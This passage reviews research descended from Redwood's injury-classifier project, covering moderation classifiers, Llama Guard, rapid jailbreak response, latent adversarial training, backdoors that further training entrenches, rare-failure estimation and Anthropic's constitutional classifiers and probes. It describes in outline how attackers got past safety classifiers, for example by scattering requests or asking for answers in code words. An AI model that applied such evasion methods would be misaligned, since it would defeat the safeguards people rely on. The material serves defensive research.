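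Redwood's courses reached many more people. About 40 attended its first machine learning bootcamp, in December 2021, and Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety. ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said in 2023 that it got more recruits from Redwood's courses, former staff and applicants than from any other single source. Three of its employees had come from this source, and it was trying out two more people.

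## Adversarial training and moderation research, 2022 to 2024

Ziegler and colleagues ended their 2022 paper by calling for stronger attacks (including automatic ones), experiments with larger classifiers, and better ways to measure very low failure rates. The team's September post added questions about frequent retraining and relaxed adversarial training. By the end of 2024, other researchers had worked on most of these topics, though often for reasons that had little to do with Redwood.

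### Classifiers for real traffic

Three months after Redwood's paper, OpenAI described a classifier for text going into and out of its language models. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first wrote rules for five broad categories of harm: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier also scored three severe subcategories separately, such as sexual content involving minors. Like Redwood, OpenAI found that labellers needed rulings on many borderline cases, and it held regular sessions to settle them and rewrite the instructions.

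Some of these harms are rare. Only 0.017 per cent of the prompts that OpenAI sampled contained hateful threats, so a team picking prompts at random would have to label nearly 600,000 to find 100 examples. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. OpenAI picked some texts at random, some because the classifier scored them high for a category, and some because it scored them close to 50 per cent, where it was least certain. In a test of three rounds, the team picked about 2,000 texts per round from a pool of 500,000. About 40 per cent of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4 per cent of those chosen at random.

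This kind of active learning would seldom find the failures that worried Redwood. The passage in which a man's eyes explode scored 0.10 per cent, so a search for high or uncertain scores would have missed it, and only random sampling could have found it. Redwood paid people to attack its classifier because it wanted texts that the classifier confidently got wrong.

OpenAI's staff also attacked each new version of their classifier. They found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets, and that it could mistake "I hate black cats!" for racism. In September, dmz warned of a similar problem, in which a classifier learns the style of the attacks instead of the harm. OpenAI had already published by then and had seen the problem in academic datasets, so it must have found it independently. One of OpenAI's remedies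 was to add 69,000 artificial examples that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets. This raised the classifier's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of harmful texts a classifier catches and what share of the texts it flags are harmful.

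Markov and colleagues describe the attack tool from Redwood's paper and cite the paper, along with Dinan's study, as evidence that training on attacks makes classifiers more robust. They also cite it in suggesting that moderation classifiers could eventually help to provide high-stakes reliability. They planned to give their own attackers an interface inspired by Redwood's tool and by Dynabench, a platform for collecting adversarial examples. The plan is good evidence that an idea passed from Redwood to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built the interface.

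In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as Redwood's classifier had. The model reads a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it gives to that first word serves as the score. During training, the team sometimes deleted a category that a text violated and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply whatever list it received. A company can therefore try out a new policy by editing the list.

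Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers trained Llama Guard on three quarters of them. On the prompts in the remaining quarter, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's classifier 0.764, but Meta had labelled these prompts by its own taxonomy. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847. Llama Guard's score rose to 0.872 when the team added a few examples of each category to its instructions. These scores don't measure how often either classifier would miss harmful text at a very strict threshold, which was Redwood's main concern.

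Inan and colleagues describe no active learning and no rounds of attack and retraining in the Llama Guard paper. They cite OpenAI's paper but not Redwood's, and they cite Dinan's 2019 study only for the point that a dialogue system may produce inappropriate text. Jason Weston, one of Dinan's co-authors, was an early reviewer of the Llama Guard paper. The paper therefore appears to draw on content moderation and Meta's own earlier research. Any influence from Redwood probably came through OpenAI.

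### Retraining after an attack succeeds

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor, Llama Guard 2, against six known kinds of jailbreak, which are techniques for getting harmful answers from a model trained to refuse. Llama Guard 2 checked every prompt sent to three language models. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker hides the request inside a task such as completing a table. In another, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Every kind worked at least sometimes on every model, except that one kind never worked on GPT-4o.

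These attacks are relevant to two of Redwood's questions. Llama Guard 2 had 8 billion parameters and still let attacks through, so using a larger classifier was not enough by itself to stop them. Automatic attackers, which Redwood had failed to train, had become standard tools.

Some of the best published defences against jailbreaks had failed within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest accepting that some attacks will succeed and quickly blocking others of the same kind. Their most effective method works like this:

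1. The developer finds an example of a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and writes variants that ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer trains the classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

After the classifier had trained on variants of just one example per strategy, attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6 per cent less often. Modified attacks that the researchers had held back from training, such as requests in Morse code when the training examples used simpler ciphers, succeeded 93.6 per cent less often. When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks of both sorts succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it trained on the variants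 too. Redwood had similarly multiplied its examples by having GPT-3 paraphrase what its contractors wrote.

Another language model judged whether each attack had worked. Shlegeris's 2021 argument implies that this model should have been the classifier. Peng and colleagues assume that this isn't possible, because a thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run while a user waits. A company could still run the check afterwards and use the results to train a faster classifier.

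Rapid response resembles dmz's advice to retrain often on small batches, but dmz meant retraining during development. In rapid response, someone has already obtained a harmful answer by the time the developer retrains. Peng and colleagues concede that this may be inadequate when a single answer can do great harm, the case Redwood had set out to solve. Because Peng and colleagues prepared all the test attacks in advance, the experiment shows how well a classifier adapts to attacks it has seen, but does not test whether attackers would run out of ideas if the developer kept retraining.

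The paper cites Redwood's paper once, as one of two sources for the statement that robustness to jailbreaks is an unsolved problem. It also thanks Shlegeris for feedback on the project's direction, so he could have passed on the advice about retraining in conversation. However, Peng and colleagues give the quick failure of other defences and a decade of limited progress with image classifiers as their reasons, so they could have reached the same conclusion without Redwood. Peng, Perez and Sharma also worked on *Constitutional Classifiers*.

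### Attacking the activations

Paul Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which Redwood had hoped to try, before he proposed the injury project. He suggested that the adversary could provide a "pseudo-input", such as a partial description of an input. For example, it could specify "an input that contains the solution to this puzzle" without being able to solve the puzzle.

Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out Christiano's two conditions for relaxed adversarial training to work. First, if the model behaves unacceptably on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily. Second, the model must be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs fairly easily. The second condition rules out pseudo-inputs such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

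A month after Redwood's paper, Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed a more concrete version in which the adversary changes the model's activations. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the answer to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve. The adversary can't write such an input, but the network may contain a value that records whether the answer has appeared, and the adversary can change that value. An adversary with no restrictions could force any model to fail, so Jermyn proposed keeping it away from the last few layers and limiting how many activations it could change, and by how much. One commenter objected that a limit on size might prevent the large change needed to trigger the misbehavior. Another feared that the training would make the model's internal workings harder to interpret.

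Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the idea on images and text. They trained a network to solve this problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the network up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, and θ stands for the weights of both. For each input xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ, the adversary searches for a change δᵢ to the activations f(xᵢ), no larger than ε, that raises the loss L as much as possible. The researchers then adjust the weights to reduce the loss with that change applied, and repeat.

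Ordinary adversarial training changes the input instead, so the inner part becomes g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)). This is awkward with text because you can't change a word slightly, whereas activations are numbers that can change by any amount. However, when activations are changed directly, there may be no real input that could produce them, so the model may learn to resist failures that could never happen.

For one of their tasks, Casper and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model, the kind Redwood had used, on Redwood's original injury data. They planted eight backdoors by repeating eight mislabelled snippets 250 times each, then trained the classifier further on clean data with each method. Their version of ordinary adversarial training altered the numbers that represent the words, while latent adversarial training made its changes at the third of the model's 24 layers.

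The researchers tested the classifiers on attacks that people had written for Redwood. On a measure that combines robustness with performance on ordinary text, the latent method's improvement was 1.1 per cent larger than the other method's. The difference was 1.0 per cent for removing backdoors, but for images it was 68 per cent on unfamiliar attacks. Neither method used human-written attacks in training, so the comparison doesn't show whether Redwood should have attacked activations instead of paying contractors. The researchers also found that latent training was sensitive to the choice of layer and less predictable.

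Casper and colleagues cite Redwood's paper as the source of the data, and for its finding that classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the kind of attack they had trained on. They clearly took the test from Redwood, but the method is older. Other researchers had perturbed the activations of image classifiers by 2018, and the team thanks Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts on the idea. Redwood's interest in relaxed adversarial training also went back to Christiano. The team thanks Lawrence Chan too, who co-wrote both the injury paper and the causal scrubbing report, so the two groups had some direct contact.

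Later research made the attacks more specific. In Casper's experiments, the adversary only tried to raise the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also from 2024, points out that this makes no use of what developers know about particular failures. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that in the targeted version, the adversary steers the activations towards particular harmful behaviours. This suits a company that knows what it wants to prevent, but it partly abandons the original aim of fixing failures that nobody had foreseen.

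### Training that entrenches a backdoor

Adversarial training can also make a hidden failure worse. Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in the chat model Llama 2 and then trained it further on examples without the triggers. In some runs, this further training entrenched the backdoors, making the model more likely to produce the planted text when it saw a trigger. This happened with ordinary and latent adversarial training, and also with random changes to the activations, so the effect didn't require an adversary in these experiments. Casper and colleagues report that Hubinger and others had also seen adversarial training entrench a backdoor in a language model in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

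An entrenched backdoor could be hard to notice. If training penalises a model for misbehaving on inputs without the real trigger, the model could avoid the penalty by behaving well in general, or by learning to recognise the trigger more precisely and misbehaving only when it appears. A developer who didn't know the trigger would see the same improvement in both cases.

If the injury classifier had learned the style of the attacks, as dmz suspected, the developer's tests would make it look better than it was, too. But such a classifier would only fail to improve on other texts, whereas the backdoored models got worse on the inputs that mattered. Redwood saw little sign that its classifier had got worse, since most of the final version's weaknesses seemed to predate the adversarial training. But Redwood had not planted any backdoors, so it could not have seen one become entrenched.

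Daniel Ziegler, who led the injury project, co-wrote *Sleeper Agents*. He brought direct experience of Redwood's adversarial training to that research, though the author list doesn't show what he contributed.

### Failures too rare to sample

Redwood had found too few failures on ordinary text to tell whether adversarial training helped there. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, addresses this kind of problem. It studies how to estimate the probability of an output so rare that a random sample would almost certainly not include it.

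Their most successful approach was importance sampling. You deliberately sample the inputs that are most likely to cause the rare output, and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the normal probability of an input x, and q(x) its probability under your altered sampling. The probability that the model M produces the output t is then:

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x drawn from q of ( p(x) ÷ q(x) ) × 1[M(x) = t]

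The last term is 1 if the model produces t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails only when a certain word appears, which normally happens in one input in a million. If you put the word into half your samples, half of them will fail. Each failure is weighted by one millionth divided by one half, or two millionths, so the average over all samples is one in a million, the true failure rate. Redwood's weights for difficult prompts made a similar correction, but Redwood still sampled ordinary stories, so the weights could not help it find more failures.

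The hard part is choosing q. In one of Wu and Hilton's two versions, it is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp( Mₜ(x) ÷ T )

where Mₜ(x) is the score that the model gives to t, and a lower T makes the sampling concentrate more on inputs with high scores. Since nobody can sample from this distribution directly, the researchers start with one input and repeatedly replace a token, guided by the gradient of the score. They adapted this search from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

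"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested its methods on small models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model predicting a particular token after a random string of text. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each type, and the tokens selected had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities, fewer than the number of snippets in Redwood's test set. Redwood's baseline classifier had missed 2 injuries in about 100,000 snippets, so these events were roughly 2 to 20,000 times rarer than its misses. Both versions of importance sampling gave better estimates than the other methods, and the version with the gradual search worked best on the larger models.

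Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more excited about methods that never have to find a failure. One such method splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could work where searching for a failure is hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

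A developer could also use such an estimate in training, by adjusting a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since it depends on finding failures and training on them. The methods that work from activations would offer a new way to train against failures.

These methods would not have given Redwood a better figure for its classifier, because they need a program that recognises the failure, and Redwood needed people to recognise injuries. Wu and Hilton also used strings of independently drawn tokens, which are very different from stories. They suggest that another language model's judgement could replace the programmed rule, but that model's mistakes might then be more common than the failures.

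Wu and Hilton don't cite Redwood's paper, though Hilton had read a draft of it. They do cite a 2019 paper by Stefan Webb and colleagues on rare failures of image classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended that paper's method for future work. Like Redwood's researchers, Wu and Hilton were concerned with behaviour so catastrophic that it must not happen even once in deployment. Christiano had advised both groups, and his influence explains the resemblance at least as well as Hilton's reading of the draft does.

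By July 2026, researchers better understood where these methods fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs, so it gives an estimate of zero. Treating uncorrelated activations as independent mainly gives estimates that are too high. The paper proposes dividing the search into stages instead. If one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million, although no single stage is rare. Webb's method, which Redwood had recommended in 2022, divides the problem in the same way.

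## Classifier safeguards at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, several people who would soon build Anthropic's classifiers worked on a problem much like Redwood's. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop a language model from helping anyone build a bomb, without making it worse at anything else. They expected this narrow ban to be easier to enforce than a company's full usage policy. Three of them, Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, worked at Anthropic, and Perez set the project's initial direction.

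An answer counted as a failure only if it added correct technical details that the user had not supplied, and if a middle-school student could then build a lethal device. People judged the answers because an automatic judge could also be used as the filter, which would then score perfectly against its own judgments.

Every defence failed against at least one attack. In the test closest to Redwood's project, the team trained three versions of GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks, each with a different share of harmless data. These versions almost completely resisted automated attacks that resembled the training examples, but a hand-written request of a different kind succeeded between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Redwood had suspected that its own classifier had the same weakness.

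The team then built a classifier by giving written instructions to GPT-4o, a much larger model than Redwood's. The classifier read the user's request together with the answer and worked through a checklist before giving a verdict. Volunteers tried to fool it more than 3,000 times and found six attacks that worked, which the team used to improve the instructions. One of 321 published attacks still got through every time. Because the classifier gave a verdict rather than a score, the team had no threshold to lower. Wang and colleagues blamed the hand-written instructions and suggested training the classifier on examples instead.

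### Training from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 were two language models trained to keep people from getting a third model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input classifier checked what the user wrote, and the output classifier checked the third model's answer.

The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. In the published example on chemical weapons, the classifier should block advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow questions about school chemistry or cooking. It should also ignore phishing scams and fake IDs, which are harmful but outside its scope.

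Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into classifiers as follows:

1. They had a language model write questions on every topic in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers. They used a model without the usual training to refuse.
2. They removed accidental refusals, which would have taught the classifiers the wrong thing.
3. They varied the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, often in combination.
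4. They gave a language model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and had it invent new attacks, including some that ran over several turns of conversation.
5. They trained the two classifiers on all this text, together with harmless text from other sources.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before the answer is finished, but each training text has only one label, which applies to the whole text. For a text of T tokens t₁ to t_T, with label y equal to 1 if it is harmful, the team minimised this loss:

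L = λ × L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE( y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k) ), summed over k = 1 to T

The first term continues to train the classifier on ordinary next-token prediction, which limits how far training can distort the model, and λ sets the weight of this term. The second term trains the classifier to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete text will be harmful. L_BCE is a standard penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label.

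There were two ways to calculate p. The simpler one uses the classifier's score at the current token. The other uses its highest score so far, which better matches how the system works in practice. If the score rises to 90 per cent and then falls to 20, the fall comes too late, because the system has already cut the answer off. But training on the highest score adjusts the model at only one position, which can make training unstable. The team therefore blended the two:

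p = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

Cutting an answer off helps only if it happens before the answer gives harmful information. To check whether the classifier acts in time, the team took about 10,000 answers to attacks and cut each one where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

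### Three thousand hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, an easier goal than Redwood's, which was a classifier that never failed. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. An attacker might still get a few answers, but making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

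They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a beginner completes a step 95 per cent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 per cent of the time with a half-detailed one. If the safeguards leave full detail for 60 per cent of the steps and half for the rest, the average success rate per step falls from 95 to 77 per cent. Over 50 steps, that drop makes complete success about 36,000 times less likely. Sharma and colleagues put the median reduction at about 100,000-fold. The model assumes that the steps are independent and that the beginner can't recover from a mistake by asking again, so neither figure is a forecast. However, the model explains why Anthropic could accept some failures that Redwood would have counted as catastrophes.

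To test whether a prototype met this goal, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 per report for getting the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model compared each answer with those of an unguarded model.

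None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When the team required similar detail, the best attacker answered six questions across all reports. One report that had seemed to succeed completely relied on a software bug that kept showing text after the classifier had flagged it.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. The team therefore trained new classifiers covering chemical weapons, with a much longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. The protected model blocked over 95 per cent of attacks that used techniques held back from training, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points,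 or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the protected model.

The bounty hunters attacked the prototype, while the practical version faced only automated tests in the paper. People got further in a public demo that Anthropic ran in February 2025, with eight levels and 339 participants. According to an unofficial online summary of the research, the system withstood attacks for five days, but four people eventually passed every level, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. In May, Anthropic moved its bounty hunters on to the classifiers guarding its new model, Claude Opus 4, as its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced.

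### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's testers got past separate input and output classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden request across harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble it, so the input classifier did not flag it. Others got the model to answer in substitute words or metaphors, which the output classifier did not flag because it checked the answer without the question.

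These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions right, but under two such attacks it got 32.3 and 49 per cent. The difference between the attacks worried the team because it suggested that people could find new ones that reduced the model's ability less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. The existing input classifier worked well when the team also showed it the answer, so they did not need a new training method.

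Redwood's classifier had scored the prompt and completion together from the start. Anthropic's attackers used a trick like the coded text message about snow in Redwood's examples, which a filter that checks only the completion can't reliably catch.

For both designs, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but this could be chance. At the old rate, one would expect about four in 226,000 attempts, and would see two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. How the attacks worked is better evidence for the new design, since some of them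 depended on hiding the question from the filter.

### A cheap probe first

The exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more compute than the separate ones. Anthropic first reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have many false positives because flagging an exchange leads only to a second check, not directly to a refusal. It used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The average compute per exchange was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's, and the first check accounted for more than three quarters of that.

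The team then replaced the first check with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team estimates that for a mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

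A probe also has to judge unfinished text. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to describe a weapon. The 2025 loss starts by applying each text's final label to every position, so it pulls the score for the shared paragraph towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position t this weight:

w_t = exp(z_t ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_s ÷ τ), where the sum runs over all positions s

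z_t is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger a refusal. A higher score means the probe rates the text as more harmful. τ controls how unequal the weights are. For example, if a harmful text has three positions with raw scores of −2, −2 and 3, and τ is 1, the last position gets about 98.7 per cent of the weight, so the low scores on the first two add almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless text, the same rule puts most of the weight on any position with a mistakenly high score.

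On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two worked better than either alone, because they made different mistakes. In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

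The table compares the four designs, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues:

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
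| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent.

The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, with one found in 198,000 attempts. But that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate measured for the separate classifiers. Redwood had the same difficulty comparing classifiers that missed two or three injuries each. The three newer designs together provide better evidence. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against them, and if the newer designs were no safer than the old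 one, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20.

Such counts also depend on who is attacking. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, meaning one attack that gets the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report none for the final system, which attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break. The absence of a reported universal jailbreak for the final system would be stronger evidence of safety if the bounty hunters had found one for the cascade.

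OpenAI also used a cascade for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025. A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation touched on a dangerous subject such as biology, and a more expensive one then examined the conversations that did. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. A subject filter sends many innocent biology students' conversations to the second stage, which adds expense but need not lead to refusals. The filter could also miss an attacker who hides the subject.

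Anthropic measured its 0.05 per cent refusal rate by running the final system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system's probe depends on Sonnet 4.5's activations, so the company can't simply move it to a newer model. Each later model needs a newly trained probe and new attacks to test it, so the 2026 figures don't measure how well a later model's safeguards work. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that no AI system then on the market had perfectly robust defences.

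### Redwood's lessons, one by one

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* drew its lessons from one small classifier and its contractors. Anthropic's work is a rough test of those lessons on a much larger scale.

Redwood's contractors had written borderline injuries because those were the easiest way to earn a success. Anthropic's bounty hunters found a similar shortcut. In the highest-scoring reports, they mostly reworded the questions until they looked innocent, or got the model to write such long answers that some sentences matched the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. For its later tests, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, and added a bonus for very detailed answers. This is close to dmz's recommendation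 to train on the most egregious failures, though Anthropic used the attacks at least as much to test its classifiers as to train them.

The bomb study supports Ziegler's related idea of defining a catastrophe narrowly but training the filter to reject more than the definition covers. Wang and colleagues saw advantages in telling their classifier to flag bomb-related content even when it did not meet their strict definition.

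Written rules made it much easier to retrain often on small batches. When Anthropic's researchers noticed a weakness during development, they could generate new examples without waiting for contractors to write them, and they say this let them adapt quickly. But they did not compare frequent with occasional retraining on the same amount of data, so they did not answer Redwood's question about how much the frequency matters.

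The best evidence for building strong attack tools comes from the experts who broke the cascade, who used automated tools and succeeded where a well-paid bounty had not. Redwood had seen the same thing on a small scale when its chief executive wrote a blatant injury that the contractors had not found. Anthropic also warns against relying on automated tests alone, because developers may only improve their scores on a limited set of attacks. It found that attackers worked better when given sample questions and marking schemes.

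A classifier can learn to recognize the style of attacks instead of the harm itself, and Anthropic guarded against this only partly. It varied harmless training texts as well as harmful ones, so that the classifier would not treat an odd translation or paraphrase as dangerous in itself. But it also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code for talking to the chatbot, whatever the code was for. That makes sense for a company, since few ordinary customers need such a code. It would have been a worse idea for Redwood, because Redwood wanted to know whether a model could learn to avoid the harm itself.

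Redwood warned that such a classifier might stop only attacks like those in its training data. The automated test of the 2025 version is reassuring because it included 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from that version's training data. The public demo is less reassuring. Both results could hold, since people can adapt their attacks to a classifier, while the automated test used a fixed list.

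The bomb study is very close to Redwood's work in its focus on catastrophes that require competence. Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent what they called competent failures, so they did not count an attack if the model merely repeated what the attacker had supplied, which even a model with random weights could do. Helping with a weapon is also a much better example of a catastrophe that requires competence than describing a bruise.

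Ziegler had also proposed training the generator and dropping the separate filter. In early experiments, Anthropic's researchers trained a model not to repeat harmful behaviour that attackers had drawn out of it. The improvement did not carry over reliably, for instance from prose to computer code, so they turned to classifiers. This counts against training the generator as a practical defence, but it doesn't refute Ziegler, who proposed the change mainly to learn about a model's intentions.

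Redwood attributed part of its failure to using too small a model, but it didn't include using a bigger one among its five lessons because Ziegler thought that would teach people little about alignment. Sharma and colleagues later trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. More training data also helped. These results make it more likely that Redwood's model was too small. The probe, a tiny classifier, did well by using what a large model had already computed, which suggests that performance depends on how much information a classifier can draw on.

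### Who learned from whom

The reference lists show little sign of the injury project. Sharma and colleagues cite Redwood's paper on AI control only when discussing threats from misaligned models that the written rules could be extended to cover. They also cite the OpenAI moderation paper, the bomb study and Casper's work on latent adversarial training, all of which cite the injury paper. But Sharma and colleagues cite these works for other points, such as the importance of good data.

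The 2026 list also leaves out the injury paper but includes a 2025 paper, with Redwood staff among its authors, on combining several monitors under a limited budget. Cunningham and colleagues contrast that paper's approach with their own simpler arrangement. The list also includes an Anthropic post, co-written by Fabien Roger, on classifiers that reuse a model's activations and need little compute. Roger had moved from Redwood to Anthropic, so Redwood may have had some influence on the probes through him. But he had joined Redwood after the injury project, so any such influence would come from Redwood's later research.

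Of the three lists, only the 2024 bomb study's includes the injury paper. Wang and colleagues note that Redwood, like them, sought high-stakes reliability and did not achieve it. They say their work differed in using more powerful models and defences other than adversarial training with human attackers. Perez, Sharma and Mu therefore had good reason to know of Redwood's project a month before they published their own classifiers.

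This supports Perez's answer, as reported by Shlegeris, that the injury paper had little or no influence on the classifiers. Perez probably knew about the paper, having directed a study that discussed it. Anthropic did not adopt the paper's method, and the paper's result fell short of its goal, so it may simply have been of little use. Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave feedback on the 2025 work and could have passed on a lesson that Perez did not connect with the paper, but no published source identifies one.

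The exchange classifier is the best single test of whether Anthropic had to rediscover Redwood's idea of judging input and output together. Anthropic already knew the idea when it returned to it in 2026, because three of the people behind the 2025 classifiers had used a filter of this kind in the bomb study. They had also seen the danger of separating the two texts, since they trained the input classifier to block requests for answers that would make no sense without the question. They don't explain why they still hid the question from the output classifier. Saving compute is a likely reason, since the output classifier in Anthropic's rebuilt version of that design was a smaller model, and judging everything together took 50% more compute. Anthropic changed course after its own testers got past the separate classifiers, which showed that the design using less compute was not good enough.

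## Testing circuits after causal scrubbing, late 2022 to 2024

Researchers who tested explanations of networks after 2022 drew on Redwood's work much more openly than Anthropic's classifier team did, and several had worked at Redwood. Many repeatedly used one example, the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. A Redwood team published it in November 2022.

### The circuit that picks a name

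In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. You can solve it by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the other. The team concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

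The team measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model M averaged 3.56. To run the circuit C alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Writing F for the average logit difference, they set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.
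- Completeness: the two should stay similar when you remove the same heads from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
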